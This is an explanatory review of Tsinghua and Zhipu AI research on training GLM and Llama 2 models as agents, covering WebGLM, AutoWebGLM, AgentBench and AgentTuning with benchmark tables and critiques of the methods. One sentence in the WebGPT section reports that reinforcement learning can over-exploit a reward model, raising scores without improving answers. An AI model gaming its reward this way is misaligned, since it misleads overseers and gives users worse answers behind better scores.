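# AgentTuning, WebGLM and the training of GLM models as agents at Tsinghua and Zhipu AI

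## Background: language-model agents and the Tsinghua group in 2023

In 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Zhipu AI, a company that grew out of the university, published two methods for getting a language model to act as well as talk. In June, *WebGLM* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) presented a system that answers questions from web pages it has just fetched. In October, *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented a way to train a model as an agent, which is a language model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until a task ends. The task might be to look something up in a database, buy a product on a shopping site or put a pan on the dining table in a simulated house. Both methods rely on fine-tuning, which takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

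At the time, GPT-4 and other commercial models could do a fair share of such tasks, but open models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly could not. The Tsinghua group measured this gap in August 2023, and two months later published AgentTuning as a way to close it.

### The group and the company

Jie Tang and Juanzi Li founded Zhipu AI in 2019. The company has called itself Z.ai abroad since July 2025, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Tsinghua and Zhipu AI publish together and release their code and models on GitHub and Hugging Face under the shared name THUDM. Four people co-wrote both the WebGLM and AgentTuning papers: Aohan Zeng, Xiao Liu, Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang.

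The same four had already worked together on a large model. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an open model with 130 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which the team trained on English and Chinese text between May and July 2022. Chat versions followed on 14 March 2023, with ChatGLM-130B offered as an online service and the much smaller ChatGLM-6B as a free download (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *ChatGLM*). WebGLM runs on a GLM model with 10 billion parameters, whereas the AgentTuning models are versions of Llama 2, from the American company Meta.

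### The agent loop and ReAct

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that runs some of that text as commands and adds the results to the model's input. At step t, the model receives the context c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), where each o is an observation from the environment and each a is an earlier action, and produces the next action, a_t. The rule that links context to action, written π(a_t | c_t), is the agent's policy.

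Most of the work described here uses a format called ReAct, in which the model writes out a thought before it acts. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defined this as enlarging the set of possible actions from A, the commands the environment accepts, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. A piece of text from L is a thought. It does not change the environment or return an observation, but it stays in the context and so affects what the model does next. A thought can split a goal into parts, track which parts are done, or supply common sense, such as that a desk lamp is probably on a desk.

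Yao and colleagues tested the format with PaLM-540B, a Google model. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, their best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games (the average over six prompts was 57%). When they removed the thoughts from the same examples, the best prompt succeeded in 45%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, the model answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and searches, 25.7% with searches alone and 29.4% with reasoning alone. In a sample of failures that the researchers examined, invented facts explained 56% of those from reasoning alone and none of those from ReAct. Bad reasoning caused a larger share of ReAct's failures, and in one frequent pattern the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

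Researchers disagree about whether the thoughts themselves produce ReAct's gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains in tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test problem. It reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, can hurt performance. *AgentGym2* (2026), a test of agents that includes Zhipu's GLM-4.6, still runs them in ReAct style.

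### A trajectory, step by step

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. AgentTuning (Zeng et al.) represents it as a conversation, (u₁, a₁, …, uₙ, aₙ), where each u is an input to the model from a person or the environment, and each a is the model's reply, including both its thought and its action. The attempt receives a final reward r between 0 and 1 for how far it succeeded, with 1 for complete success.

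An appendix to the paper contains a short one about films. The opening instructions tell the model to reply only in JSON, a strict data format, with one field for its thought and another for either a database query or a final answer. They add that a reply the computer cannot parse fails the task at once. The model acknowledges the rules, and the task proper begins:

- **u₁** asks for the titles of films released in 1945, sorted from most to least popular, first five only. It names the table, "movies", and its ten columns.
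- **a₁** holds a thought and a query. The thought works out that "released in 1945" means a condition on the release-year column, that the sorting needs a descending order and that a limit will cut the list to five. The query, in the database language SQL, does exactly that.
- **u₂** is the database's reply: five rows, from *Brief Encounter* to *The Lost Weekend*.
- **a₂** holds a second thought, which notes that the query ran without error and that the titles need repackaging as a list, and then submits the five titles as the answer.

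For this part of the data, Zeng and colleagues took the question and the correct query from BIRD, an existing collection of database problems, ran the query to get the rows, and then had GPT-4 fill in the thoughts, using the films example as one of the demonstrations. The thoughts therefore explain a query that was already chosen, and a model trained on such records learns to write plausible reasons before correct actions. In most of the other training data, GPT-4 worked through the task itself and wrote its thoughts as it went.

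### Prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning

There are three main ways to get a language model to produce successful trajectories. One is prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer puts instructions and a few complete examples into the input, and the model continues in the same pattern. ReAct began this way, with one to six examples per task.

Imitation, or behaviour cloning, changes the model's weights θ using trajectories recorded from a person or a stronger model. At each step, training raises the probability of the recorded action given everything that came before it, by maximising the sum over i of log π_θ(aᵢ | u₁, a₁, …, uᵢ). The reward r does not appear in this formula, so researchers can use it only beforehand, to choose which trajectories to keep.

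In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training adjusts it to increase its expected reward. The model is therefore not limited by the skill of whoever made the recordings. This method requires an environment that can score a large number of attempts and a model that sometimes succeeds, because the model can't learn from attempts that all earn zero reward.

Yao and colleagues compared prompting with imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In ALFWorld, ReAct succeeded on 71% of tasks, while an imitation system trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task succeeded on 37%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ReAct with a single example bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time. Imitation of 1,012 human trajectories gave 29.1%, and adding reinforcement learning gave 28.7%. Human experts reached 59.6%. The trained systems were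 far smaller than PaLM-540B, the model used with ReAct, so these results don't show that training is worse than prompting.

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to what AgentTuning later did. On HotpotQA, with PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods, because the smaller models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a handful of examples. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on 3,000 ReAct-generated trajectories that ended in the right answer. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four methods, and the 8-billion-parameter model using it outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model with any of the prompting methods.

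### WebGPT: imitating people who browse

A year before ReAct, OpenAI had used imitation and reinforcement learning to train WebGPT, the web-browsing model that the WebGLM team later set out to improve on (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that used a text-only browser. At each step it received a summary of the current state (the question, the visible part of the page and its past actions) and, without writing out any thoughts, issued one command: search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage or stop. When it stopped, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

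GPT-3 could not use the commands at first, so contractors demonstrated them by answering about 6,000 questions in a graphical version of the same browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The team trained a first working model to imitate these recordings. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, choosing the better answer to the same question each time. The team used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer one to the other, so an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred.

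The team used the reward model to provide the reward for reinforcement learning and to pick one of n answers written by the model, a method called best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning helped a little, with people preferring its answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Picking the best of 64 answers from the imitation model raised that figure to 68%, and adding reinforcement learning brought hardly any further gain. One explanation Nakano and colleagues offer is that reinforcement learning more easily over-exploits the reward model, raising scores without improving the answers. Their best system therefore combined imitation with best-of-64 sampling. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

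A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, which comes to roughly 5,000 hours of labour in all. In the WebGLM paper, Liu and colleagues describe the workers as experts, and at one point as full-time experts. Nakano and colleagues' own appendix describes them as 56 contractors from two outside labour suppliers, generally well educated and paid by the hour. Either way, the work was expensive, and WebGLM was an attempt to get comparable answers without that expense.

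### AgentBench: the gap in 2023

Question answering is only one kind of agent work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a broader test, *AgentBench*, with partners at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley. It has eight environments: three that involve code, three games and two based on websites. The table gives the results, on a scale from 0 to 100, for four of the 27 models they tested.

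| Environment | What the agent does | Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | CodeLlama-34B | ChatGLM-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Works in a Linux terminal | Success rate | 42.4 | 32.6 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Database | Queries and edits tables in SQL | Success rate | 32.0 | 36.7 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| Knowledge graph | Finds answers in a large web of linked facts | F1 (overlap with the right answer) | 58.8 | 25.9 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
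| Digital card game | Plays a team of fish against a fixed opponent | Win rate | 74.5 | 33.7 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Uncovers a story through yes-or-no questions | Share of the plot found | 16.6 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | Does chores in a text game | Success rate | 78.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Web shopping (WebShop) | Buys a product to match a request | Match with the request | 61.1 | 64.1 | 52.1 | 0.5 |
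| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | Chooses the next click or entry on a page | Share of steps correct | 29.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 4.9 |
| **Overall score** | | | **4.01** | **2.32** | **0.96** | **0.11** |

Liu and colleagues calculate the overall score by dividing a model's score in each environment by the mean score of all 27 models there, then averaging the eight ratios. They do this because a plain average would give more weight to environments where all models score high, such as web shopping. GPT-4's 78.0 in the household game, where the mean was 13.0, counts as 6.0, and its 61.1 in web shopping, where the mean was 30.7, counts as 2.0. An overall score of 1 therefore represents the average model of mid-2023, and GPT-4's 4.01 is a multiple of that average, not a share of tasks solved. One point in the lateral thinking puzzles, where the mean was 3.5, adds almost nine times as much to the overall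 score as one point in web shopping.

The eight commercial models averaged 2.15 and the 19 open ones 0.51. Every commercial model scored above 1, and no open model did. CodeLlama-34B, Meta's model for programming, was the best open model, while the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 0.78. The group's own ChatGLM-6B came second to last. Some of this gap must come from size, since the researchers left out open models above 70 billion parameters for lack of computing power. Individual scores are also imprecise because some tests are small, with only 50 problems in the household test and 20 in the card game. But a fourfold difference in the averages is too large to be explained by the small tests.

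In the database tasks, 53.3% of all runs ended because the model broke the required format, and in the household game 64.1% ended with an action that was not on the list of permitted ones. In the other tasks, models usually failed by running out of turns, often while repeating the same output. Format errors and forbidden actions are elementary mistakes, and it seemed plausible that a modest amount of the right training would rid the weaker models of many of them.

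Liu and colleagues had one hint about what that training might be. Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 13B share the same underlying model, but Vicuna's makers fine-tuned theirs on users' conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Vicuna scored 0.93 and Llama 2's chat version 0.77, though this is weak evidence because the two differ in more than their data. For AgentTuning, the group extended the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 on a mixture of about four fifths ordinary chatbot conversations and one fifth trajectories from agent tasks. Most of the trajectories were GPT-4's own attempts, and the tasks came from six of AgentBench's eight environments.

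## WebGLM and AutoWebGLM: from answering with web pages to operating them, 2023 to 2024

WebGLM replaces WebGPT's paid demonstrations and comparisons with cheaper training data. Its retriever finds passages on the web, its generator writes answers that cite them, and its scorer picks the best answer. Liu and colleagues trained the retriever and generator on text that GPT-3 had written, and the scorer on votes from internet forums.

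### The retriever

The retriever sends the user's question to Google once and usually gets back fewer than ten addresses. It downloads these pages in parallel. About 98% of pages arrived within five seconds this way, whereas loading them one after another took two to three minutes. The retriever then extracts the plain text and splits it into paragraphs.

To choose among the paragraphs, WebGLM uses Contriever, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers. One copy encodes the question and another encodes each paragraph, and the inner product of the two lists is the paragraph's relevance score. The five highest-scoring paragraphs go to the generator. The two copies together have at most 300 million parameters, so this step is fast.

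Without further training, Contriever often retrieved irrelevant paragraphs. Liu and colleagues judged its top five paragraphs for each of 200 questions by hand and found 68.6% relevant. When they had GPT-3 write answers with citations from the same paragraphs, 90.2% of the paragraphs it cited were relevant. They therefore trained Contriever to predict which paragraphs GPT-3 would use. Because GPT-3 sometimes attached the wrong citation number, they based the training target on Rouge-1, which measures how many single words its answer shared with each paragraph.

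On test questions, the trained retriever's ranking of paragraphs correlated at 0.62 with the ranking by overlap, compared with −0.02 for the original Contriever. The test targets also came from GPT-3's answers, so this mostly shows that the small model had learned GPT-3's patterns. Finished answers improved more modestly, with human ratings of correctness rising from 2.732 to 2.757 on a scale from 0 to 3 and the share rated truthful rising from 93% to 97%.

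### The generator and WebGLM-QA

The generator is GLM-10B, fine-tuned on a dataset called WebGLM-QA. The team built the dataset by giving GPT-3 one worked example, five retrieved paragraphs and a question from ELI5, the collection of Reddit questions that WebGPT had used. This produced 83,000 answers. A model trained on the resulting data scored 2.757 for correctness when the prompt put the question after the paragraphs, and 2.518 when it put the question before them. Long instructions not to cite useless references had little effect, and the team settled on a single plain sentence.

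GPT-3 usually reported the content of its sources correctly but sometimes gave the wrong number, or the number of a source that did not exist. A program repaired this by splitting each answer into segments at the citation marks and working out the citations afresh. Segment sᵢ receives every reference r whose overlap with it, f(sᵢ, r), reaches a threshold T:

∇ᵢ = { r : f(sᵢ, r) ≥ T }

Here ∇ᵢ is the set of references for that segment, and f is the Rouge-1 score. The team then discarded answers that shared too few words with any of the references (a sign that GPT-3 had answered from memory), cited too few of them, or had too many wrong citation numbers, which left 45,000 answers.

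To test the filtering, Liu and colleagues trained a GLM model with 2 billion parameters on each version of the data. Citation accuracy, also rated from 0 to 3, rose from 2.655 without filtering to 2.743 with it, but correctness stayed at 2.738. This is about what one would expect from a filter that counts words, since an answer can use a source's words and still misstate its meaning.

The finished 10-billion-parameter generator did as well as GPT-3, the model that had written its training data. Given the same retrieved paragraphs, the generator scored 2.757 for correctness, and GPT-3 scored 2.752 when prompted without a worked example.

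### The scorer

The generator writes several answers to each question, and the scorer, a GLM model with 6 billion parameters, chooses one. The scorer does the same job as WebGPT's reward model but was trained on the upvotes that users of question-and-answer forums gave one another's answers. The team kept questions with at least eight answers that each had more than three votes.

Raw votes made poor training data for the scorer. An early version ranked long answers above good ones, so the team cut answers to the median length for each question and dropped any shorter than half the median. Answers close together in the vote ranking also differed too little to be useful for training, so the team paired only answers more than five places apart. This gave 249,000 pairs from 93,000 questions. The scorer still began to overfit after about one pass through the data, even with 70% of its layers frozen.

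On ELI5 test questions, the scorer picked the answer with more votes in 59.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. No scorer could come near 100%, because votes also depend on jokes, timing and luck, but this accuracy is still low. Using the scorer raised correctness from 2.757 to 2.810 and the share of truthful answers from 97.0% to 99.8%, but lowered the share of answers that stuck to their references from 96.1% to 94.3%.

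### How good the answers were

In the main evaluation, 15 annotators with master's-level education rated answers to 272 questions. In a second test, evaluators ranked the systems' answers to 200 of these questions alongside one written by a person, with the order shuffled and the citation marks removed.

| Measure | WebGLM (10B) | WebGPT (175B) | WebGPT (13B) | Perplexity.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
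| Relevance of references (0–3) | 1.980 | 2.512 | 1.782 | 1.652 |
| Correctness (0–3) | 2.810 | 2.889 | 2.102 | 2.321 |
| Citation accuracy (0–3) | 2.757 | 2.837 | 2.769 | 2.512 |
| Fluency (0–3) | 2.829 | 2.457 | 2.692 | 2.718 |
| Truthful answers | 99.8% | 97.5% | 87.2% | 97.5% |
| Preferred to the human answer | 43% | 45% | 18% | 21% |

WebGLM clearly beat the WebGPT model of similar size and came close to one with more than 17 times as many parameters. With 200 questions, the difference between 43% and 45% could easily be due to chance.

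The questions came from the page where OpenAI displayed WebGPT's answers, because WebGPT itself was not open to the public. If OpenAI chose flattering examples for that page, this put WebGLM at a disadvantage. But WebGLM's training questions came from ELI5, as did most of WebGPT's, which gave both an advantage over a general search product such as Perplexity.ai. WebGLM also searched the web more than a year after WebGPT, when better pages may have been available.

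The win rates against people are hard to generalize because they evidently depend a good deal on who writes the human answers and who judges them. The 175B WebGPT model won 45% of these comparisons, but 56% when Nakano and colleagues compared its answers with those of their own demonstrators.

The most informative experiment gave WebGLM's generator the references that WebGPT-175B had collected, without using the scorer. The generator's correctness score rose from 2.757 to 2.884, almost equal to WebGPT-175B's 2.889. With no references, it fell to 1.982. So a model with 10 billion parameters could write up the evidence as well as one with 175 billion, and WebGLM's remaining weakness was retrieval.

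### The speed estimate

Liu and colleagues measured WebGLM's retrieval at 5.36 seconds per question on average: 1.81 for the search, 2.38 for fetching pages, 0.29 for extracting text and the rest for ranking. They could not run WebGPT, so they estimated its time from the browsing records on the demo page. On average, the 175B model had made 3.82 searches, followed 6.96 links and written 580 tokens (word pieces) of commands. At 20 tokens per second, the commands alone take 29 seconds. Using WebGLM's own times for a search and a page load gives

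29 + 3.82 × 1.81 + 6.96 × 2.38 ≈ 52 seconds,

or about ten times as long as WebGLM. The same sum for the 13B model gives 31 seconds, of which the commands take only 5.8. Most of WebGLM's advantage over that model therefore comes from searching once and loading pages in parallel.

These figures cover only gathering evidence. WebGLM still has to write several answers and score them. WebGPT chose the best of 64 attempts with the 175B model and the best of 16 with the 13B model, but the estimate counts only one attempt for each.

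WebGLM saves this time by always running the same steps in the same order, rather than letting the model choose the next one. If the first search returns poor pages, WebGLM can't rephrase the query or follow a link, whereas WebGPT could do both. By the definition used here, WebGPT was an agent and WebGLM is not, which probably explains much of the difference in their references. Zhipu's later GLM-4 All Tools went back to browsing in several rounds.

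### AutoWebGLM: a model that operates pages

The group's next web system, *AutoWebGLM*, did choose its own actions. Lai, Yao and colleagues (2024) built it from ChatGLM3-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It clicks, types and scrolls to complete tasks in a browser. Several of the WebGLM researchers worked on it, including Hanyu Lai and Xiao Liu.

A web page's HTML is often far too long for a small model to read. AutoWebGLM's pruning program starts from the elements that a user can operate, such as buttons and text boxes. It keeps a limited number of the elements that enclose each one, sit inside it or are next to it, and deletes most of the rest, along with empty wrappers. At each step the model receives this shortened page, the task, its position on the page, the open tabs and its previous actions. It replies with one command and a brief explanation. The ten commands are click,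 hover, select an option, type, scroll, go back or forward, jump to an address, switch tabs, ask the user for help, and finish with an answer.

Training data was the harder problem. Lai and colleagues first asked GPT-3.5 to invent simple tasks and the operations to solve them, but the operations were too often wrong. They then had a program pick a real element on a page and an operation that would work on it, and GPT-3.5 wrote a one-step task to fit. Even the best models of the time were too unreliable for longer tasks, so 20 annotators spent a month carrying out tasks in Chrome while a plugin recorded them. GPT-4 then read each complete recording and wrote an intention for every step. The group had built WebGLM without paid demonstrators, but needed them once the model had to act. The whole collection came to about 10,000 recordings.

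Training had three stages. The first was imitation, with a curriculum that put easy examples before hard ones. The model learned to describe pages and perform single operations, and then moved on to the long recordings.

Lai and colleagues call the second stage reinforcement learning, though the model did not act on live websites during it. It produced 20 attempts at each example from the long recordings, and the team compared them with the recorded answer. Examples that the model always or never got right were dropped. From the others, the team built about 13,000 pairs of a right output y_w and a wrong output y_l for the same input x, and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

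L = −E[ log σ( β log (π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log (π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy from before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β, set to 0.15, controls how far π_θ may diverge from π_ref. The loss falls as π_θ makes the right output more likely and the wrong one less likely, relative to π_ref. Training with DPO alone was unstable, so the team added the ordinary imitation loss.

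The third stage, rejection sampling, did take place in working environments. The model attempted many tasks, and the team fine-tuned it on the successful attempts, separately for each of two simulated environments. MiniWoB++ consists of miniature pages with tasks such as entering a date, and the model produced about 15,000 successful attempts there. WebArena has working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository, and checks whether a task has been completed. The model produced only 240 successful attempts there, with 64 tries per task.

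### What AutoWebGLM scored

| Test | Measure | AutoWebGLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWebBench, English, familiar / new sites | Steps correct | 64.8 / 58.6 | 38.6 / 39.7 |
| AutoWebBench, Chinese, familiar / new sites | Steps correct | 65.4 / 61.8 | 36.7 / 36.3 |
| Mind2Web | Steps correct | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| MiniWoB++ | Tasks completed | 89.3 | 32.1 |
| WebArena | Tasks completed | 18.2 | 14.4 |

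AutoWebBench is the team's own test, with 50 recordings in each of its four parts. The recordings come from the same collection as the training data, so AutoWebGLM, unlike GPT-4, had learned from the same annotators' way of working. AutoWebGLM had also trained on Mind2Web's training set. On that test, GPT-4 chose from 10 candidate elements per step and AutoWebGLM from 50. The results show that a small model with specialised training could beat a large general one at this work, but they are weaker evidence of which was the better web agent overall.

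AutoWebGLM's WebArena result needs the most caution because the model had practised on the same websites. It completed 8.3% of the tasks after imitation and 8.5% after DPO, well below GPT-4. Rejection sampling then raised the score to 18.2%. The researchers wrote new requests for that stage to avoid copying the test, but they based them on WebArena's own templates. The model's lead over GPT-4 was therefore shown only on websites and types of request it had trained on. Still, it is striking that 240 successful recordings were enough to double the score.

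The researchers attributed 44% of the remaining errors to hallucination, 28% to poor recognition of graphics, 20% to misreading the task and 8% to pop-ups.

### Later results on the same test

Within the year, reinforcement learning on working websites had produced higher scores. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt tasks in WebArena while a second model judged from the final page whether each attempt had succeeded. They generated new tasks from the failed ones and filtered out those that were too easy or too hard. GLM-4-9B's success rate rose from 6.1% to 43% on WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 tasks. Qi and colleagues compared this with AutoWebGLM's 18.2%, but the comparison is loose because Lai and colleagues had reported that figure for the full test.

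In *AutoGLM*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) reached 55.2% on the same subset. They call AutoWebGLM's curriculum a useful strategy but see a basic limit in imitation, because expert recordings contain few mistakes and a model that copies them never learns how to recover from one. Training GLM-4-9B to imitate about 1,000 recordings had brought it to only 22.4%.

By 2026 WebArena had become less useful for comparing the best models. *WebChoreArena* (2025) found only small differences on it between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and attributed this largely to the difficulty and ambiguity of its tasks. Smaller models can also now do far better on it without special training. In *WebChallenger*, Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026) report 56.3% on the full test with GLM-4-32B, an open Zhipu model they did not fine-tune. Their software explores each website beforehand, shows the model summaries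 of a page's sections and combines routine steps, such as filling in a form, into one action. On WebArena-Lite the model scored 58.8% with this software and 19.4% with a minimal version. Lai and colleagues had also shortened pages and designed a set of actions for their model, but they measured only the effects of its training, so it is unknown how much of AutoWebGLM's 18.2% came from the software around it.

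## AgentTuning: Llama 2 trained on GPT-4's trajectories, and later tests of the method

AutoWebGLM learned only to operate web pages. AgentTuning, which the group had published the year before, aimed to train a model on a few kinds of task so that it improved at other kinds as well. Test tasks are called held-in if their kind appears in the training data and held-out if it doesn't. The held-out scores matter most here, because WebGPT had already shown that a model can learn a task by imitating examples of it.

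### Building AgentInstruct

The training set, AgentInstruct, contains 1,866 trajectories from six of AgentBench's environments. Zeng and colleagues collected instructions, had GPT-4 carry them out, and discarded failed attempts.

Four of the environments came with training sets, which supplied the instructions, but the database and operating-system environments had none. For databases, the team adapted questions from the BIRD collection, an approach it calls task derivation. Some of these questions became two-turn records like the 1945-films example. For more variety, the team also gave GPT-4 the question alone and kept the attempt if its answer matched the result of BIRD's query.

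BIRD only has queries that read data, so GPT-4 also wrote tasks that insert, update or delete rows. Having a model write its own training tasks is called self-instruct, and the team also used it for operating system tasks. One copy of GPT-4 wrote a Linux problem, a reference solution and a way to check answers, and a second copy tried to solve the problem. The team kept the attempt if both solutions gave the same result, even if both copies had made the same mistake.

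In each attempt, GPT-4 received a description of the task and one successful example, then worked in the ReAct format. To save money, the team used GPT-3.5 for part of Mind2Web, which had by far the most instructions. Three identical outputs in a row counted as a failure. If an output had the wrong format, the program replaced it with the permitted action whose wording was most similar.

The team then kept only trajectories with the full reward, r = 1. Mind2Web was too hard for this rule, so the team accepted r ≥ 2/3 there.

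| Environment | Source of instructions | Instructions | Trajectories kept | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | Training set | 954 | 336 | 13.5 |
| Web shopping (WebShop) | Training set | 1,485 | 351 | 3.7 |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | Training set | 23,378 | 122 | 1.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Training set | 2,501 | 324 | 6.0 |
| Operating system | Self-instruct | 647 | 195 | 3.9 |
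| Database | Self-instruct | 1,074 | 178 | 2.1 |
| Database | Task derivation | 5,302 | 360 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | | **35,341** | **1,866** | **5.2** |

Mind2Web supplied two thirds of the instructions but only 122 of the trajectories, each a single step. In the other five environments, the team kept trajectories for about 15% of the instructions.

### Mixing in ordinary conversation

Zeng and colleagues combined these trajectories with ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They took 57,096 English conversations with GPT-3.5 and 3,670 with GPT-4. Training minimises the loss

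J(θ) = −η · E_{(x,y)∼D_agent}[log π_θ(y|x)] − (1 − η) · E_{(x,y)∼D_general}[log π_θ(y|x)]

Here x is the instruction and the conversation so far, y is the recorded reply, D_agent is AgentInstruct and D_general is the set of chats. The share of agent data is η. (The paper's version lacks the minus signs, so minimising it as printed would make the recorded replies less likely.)

The team trained on a mixture of 20% trajectories (η = 0.2), 16% GPT-4 chats and 64% GPT-3.5 chats. They chose η by testing every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the smallest model and taking the one with the best score on the held-out tasks. Those tasks therefore influenced the choice of η, although the training data contained no trajectories from them.

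The starting points were the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models are called AgentLM.

### Scores on familiar and new tasks

The table compares the largest AgentLM with the Llama 2 model it was trained from and with two OpenAI models. As in AgentBench, the overall score is the average of the task scores after each is divided by a fixed number, shown in the last column.

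| Task | Llama 2 70B | AgentLM-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Held-in* | | | | | |
| ALFWorld | 6.0 | 86.0 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 20 |
| WebShop | 1.5 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 58.6 | 28 |
| Mind2Web | 0.2 | 13.5 | 15.7 | 22.6 | 9 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.0 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 52.1 | 16 |
| Operating system | 9.0 | 21.5 | 32.6 | 36.8 | 19 |
| Database | 9.3 | 37.7 | 15.0 | 33.7 | 12 |
| **Overall** | **0.27** | **2.55** | **1.59** | **2.75** | |
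| *Held-out* | | | | | |
| SciWorld (science experiments in text) | 7.9 | 20.8 | 21.2 | 36.4 | 16 |
| MiniWoB++ (miniature web pages) | 0.7 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 31 |
| WebArena (working copies of websites) | 0.62 | 3.81 | 4.56 | 6.28 | 3 |
| HotpotQA (questions over Wikipedia) | 37.5 | 41.6 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 35 |
| ReWOO (planning without seeing results) | 55.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 79.7 | 61 |
| Digital card game | 5.0 | 23.5 | 24.5 | 50.0 | 16 |
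| **Overall** | **0.51** | **1.40** | **1.49** | **2.13** | |
| *General* | | | | | |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 59.5 | 70.0 | 86.4 | |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.8 | 28.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.7 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 87.1 | |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.85 | 7.26 | 7.94 | 8.99 | |
| **Overall** | **0.95** | **0.96** | **1.15** | **1.53** | |

For AgentLM-70B on the held-out tasks, the overall score is

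(20.8/16 + 60.7/31 + 3.81/3 + 41.6/35 + 66.0/61 + 23.5/16) / 6 ≈ 1.38.

The paper reports 1.40 because the published divisors are rounded. An unrounded WebArena divisor of 2.7 instead of 3 would be enough to explain the difference. By either figure, AgentLM-70B comes close to GPT-3.5, though it is slightly behind on five of the six tasks.

On the held-in tasks, AgentLM-70B nearly matched GPT-4. Even AgentLM-7B won 84% of the household games, against 78% for GPT-4, its teacher. This result is less surprising given that AgentLM-7B learned only from GPT-4's successes and that the gap was three games out of 50. AgentLM-70B's lead over GPT-3.5 on databases is doubtful, because GPT-3.5 scored 15.0 here but 36.7 in the original AgentBench results.

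General ability hardly changed at 7B and 70B, while the 13B model lost 7% of its overall score.

### What the trajectories contributed

The held-out score was 76% higher than Llama 2's at 7B, 57% higher at 13B and 176% higher at 70B. These gains reflect both the trajectories and the chats, so Zeng and colleagues also trained each model on one kind of data alone to separate their effects.

| Training data | Held-out: 7B | 13B | 70B | Held-in: 7B | 13B | 70B |
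|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 chat) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Chats only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Trajectories only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 2.47 |
| Both (AgentLM) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.55 |

At 7B and 13B, nearly all of the held-out gain came from the chats. Adding trajectories raised the 7B model's score from 0.64 to 0.67 and lowered the 13B model's from 0.81 to 0.78. The small rise at 7B is suspect because the team had picked η = 0.2 as the best of eleven settings on these same tasks, and one of the eleven was chats only.

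At 70B the trajectories did help. Training on chats alone raised the score from 0.51 to 0.98, about half of the total gain, and adding trajectories raised it to 1.40. So the evidence that skills carried over from AgentInstruct to new kinds of task comes from one model. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such generalisation may require a certain model size.

The smaller models trained on trajectories alone scored well below the original Llama 2 on held-out tasks. The 7B model's general score also dropped to 0.22, compared with 0.63 for the mixture of trajectories and chats. Adding the chats improved even held-in scores, from 1.34 to 1.96 at 7B. The AgentTuning paper attributes these results to agent tasks drawing on general abilities, such as planning and reasoning, that training on a narrow set of tasks weakens.

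The team also tested the filter on the 7B model. Training on unfiltered trajectories lowered the held-in score from 1.96 to 1.34 and the held-out score from 0.65 to 0.47, although the unfiltered set was larger.

### Elementary errors and near-duplicates

Zeng and colleagues used simple rules to classify the errors in three held-in environments. Llama 2 often repeated itself or chose invalid actions, and AgentLM did so much less. In one knowledge-graph task, Llama 2 70B responded to an error message by telling the user to implement the missing function, whereas AgentLM-70B corrected its own call. They infer that Llama 2 already had the ability to act as an agent and that AgentTuning activated it. But a model that had merely memorised the commands of these environments would also make fewer such errors, so results on held-in tasks can't show which explanation is right.

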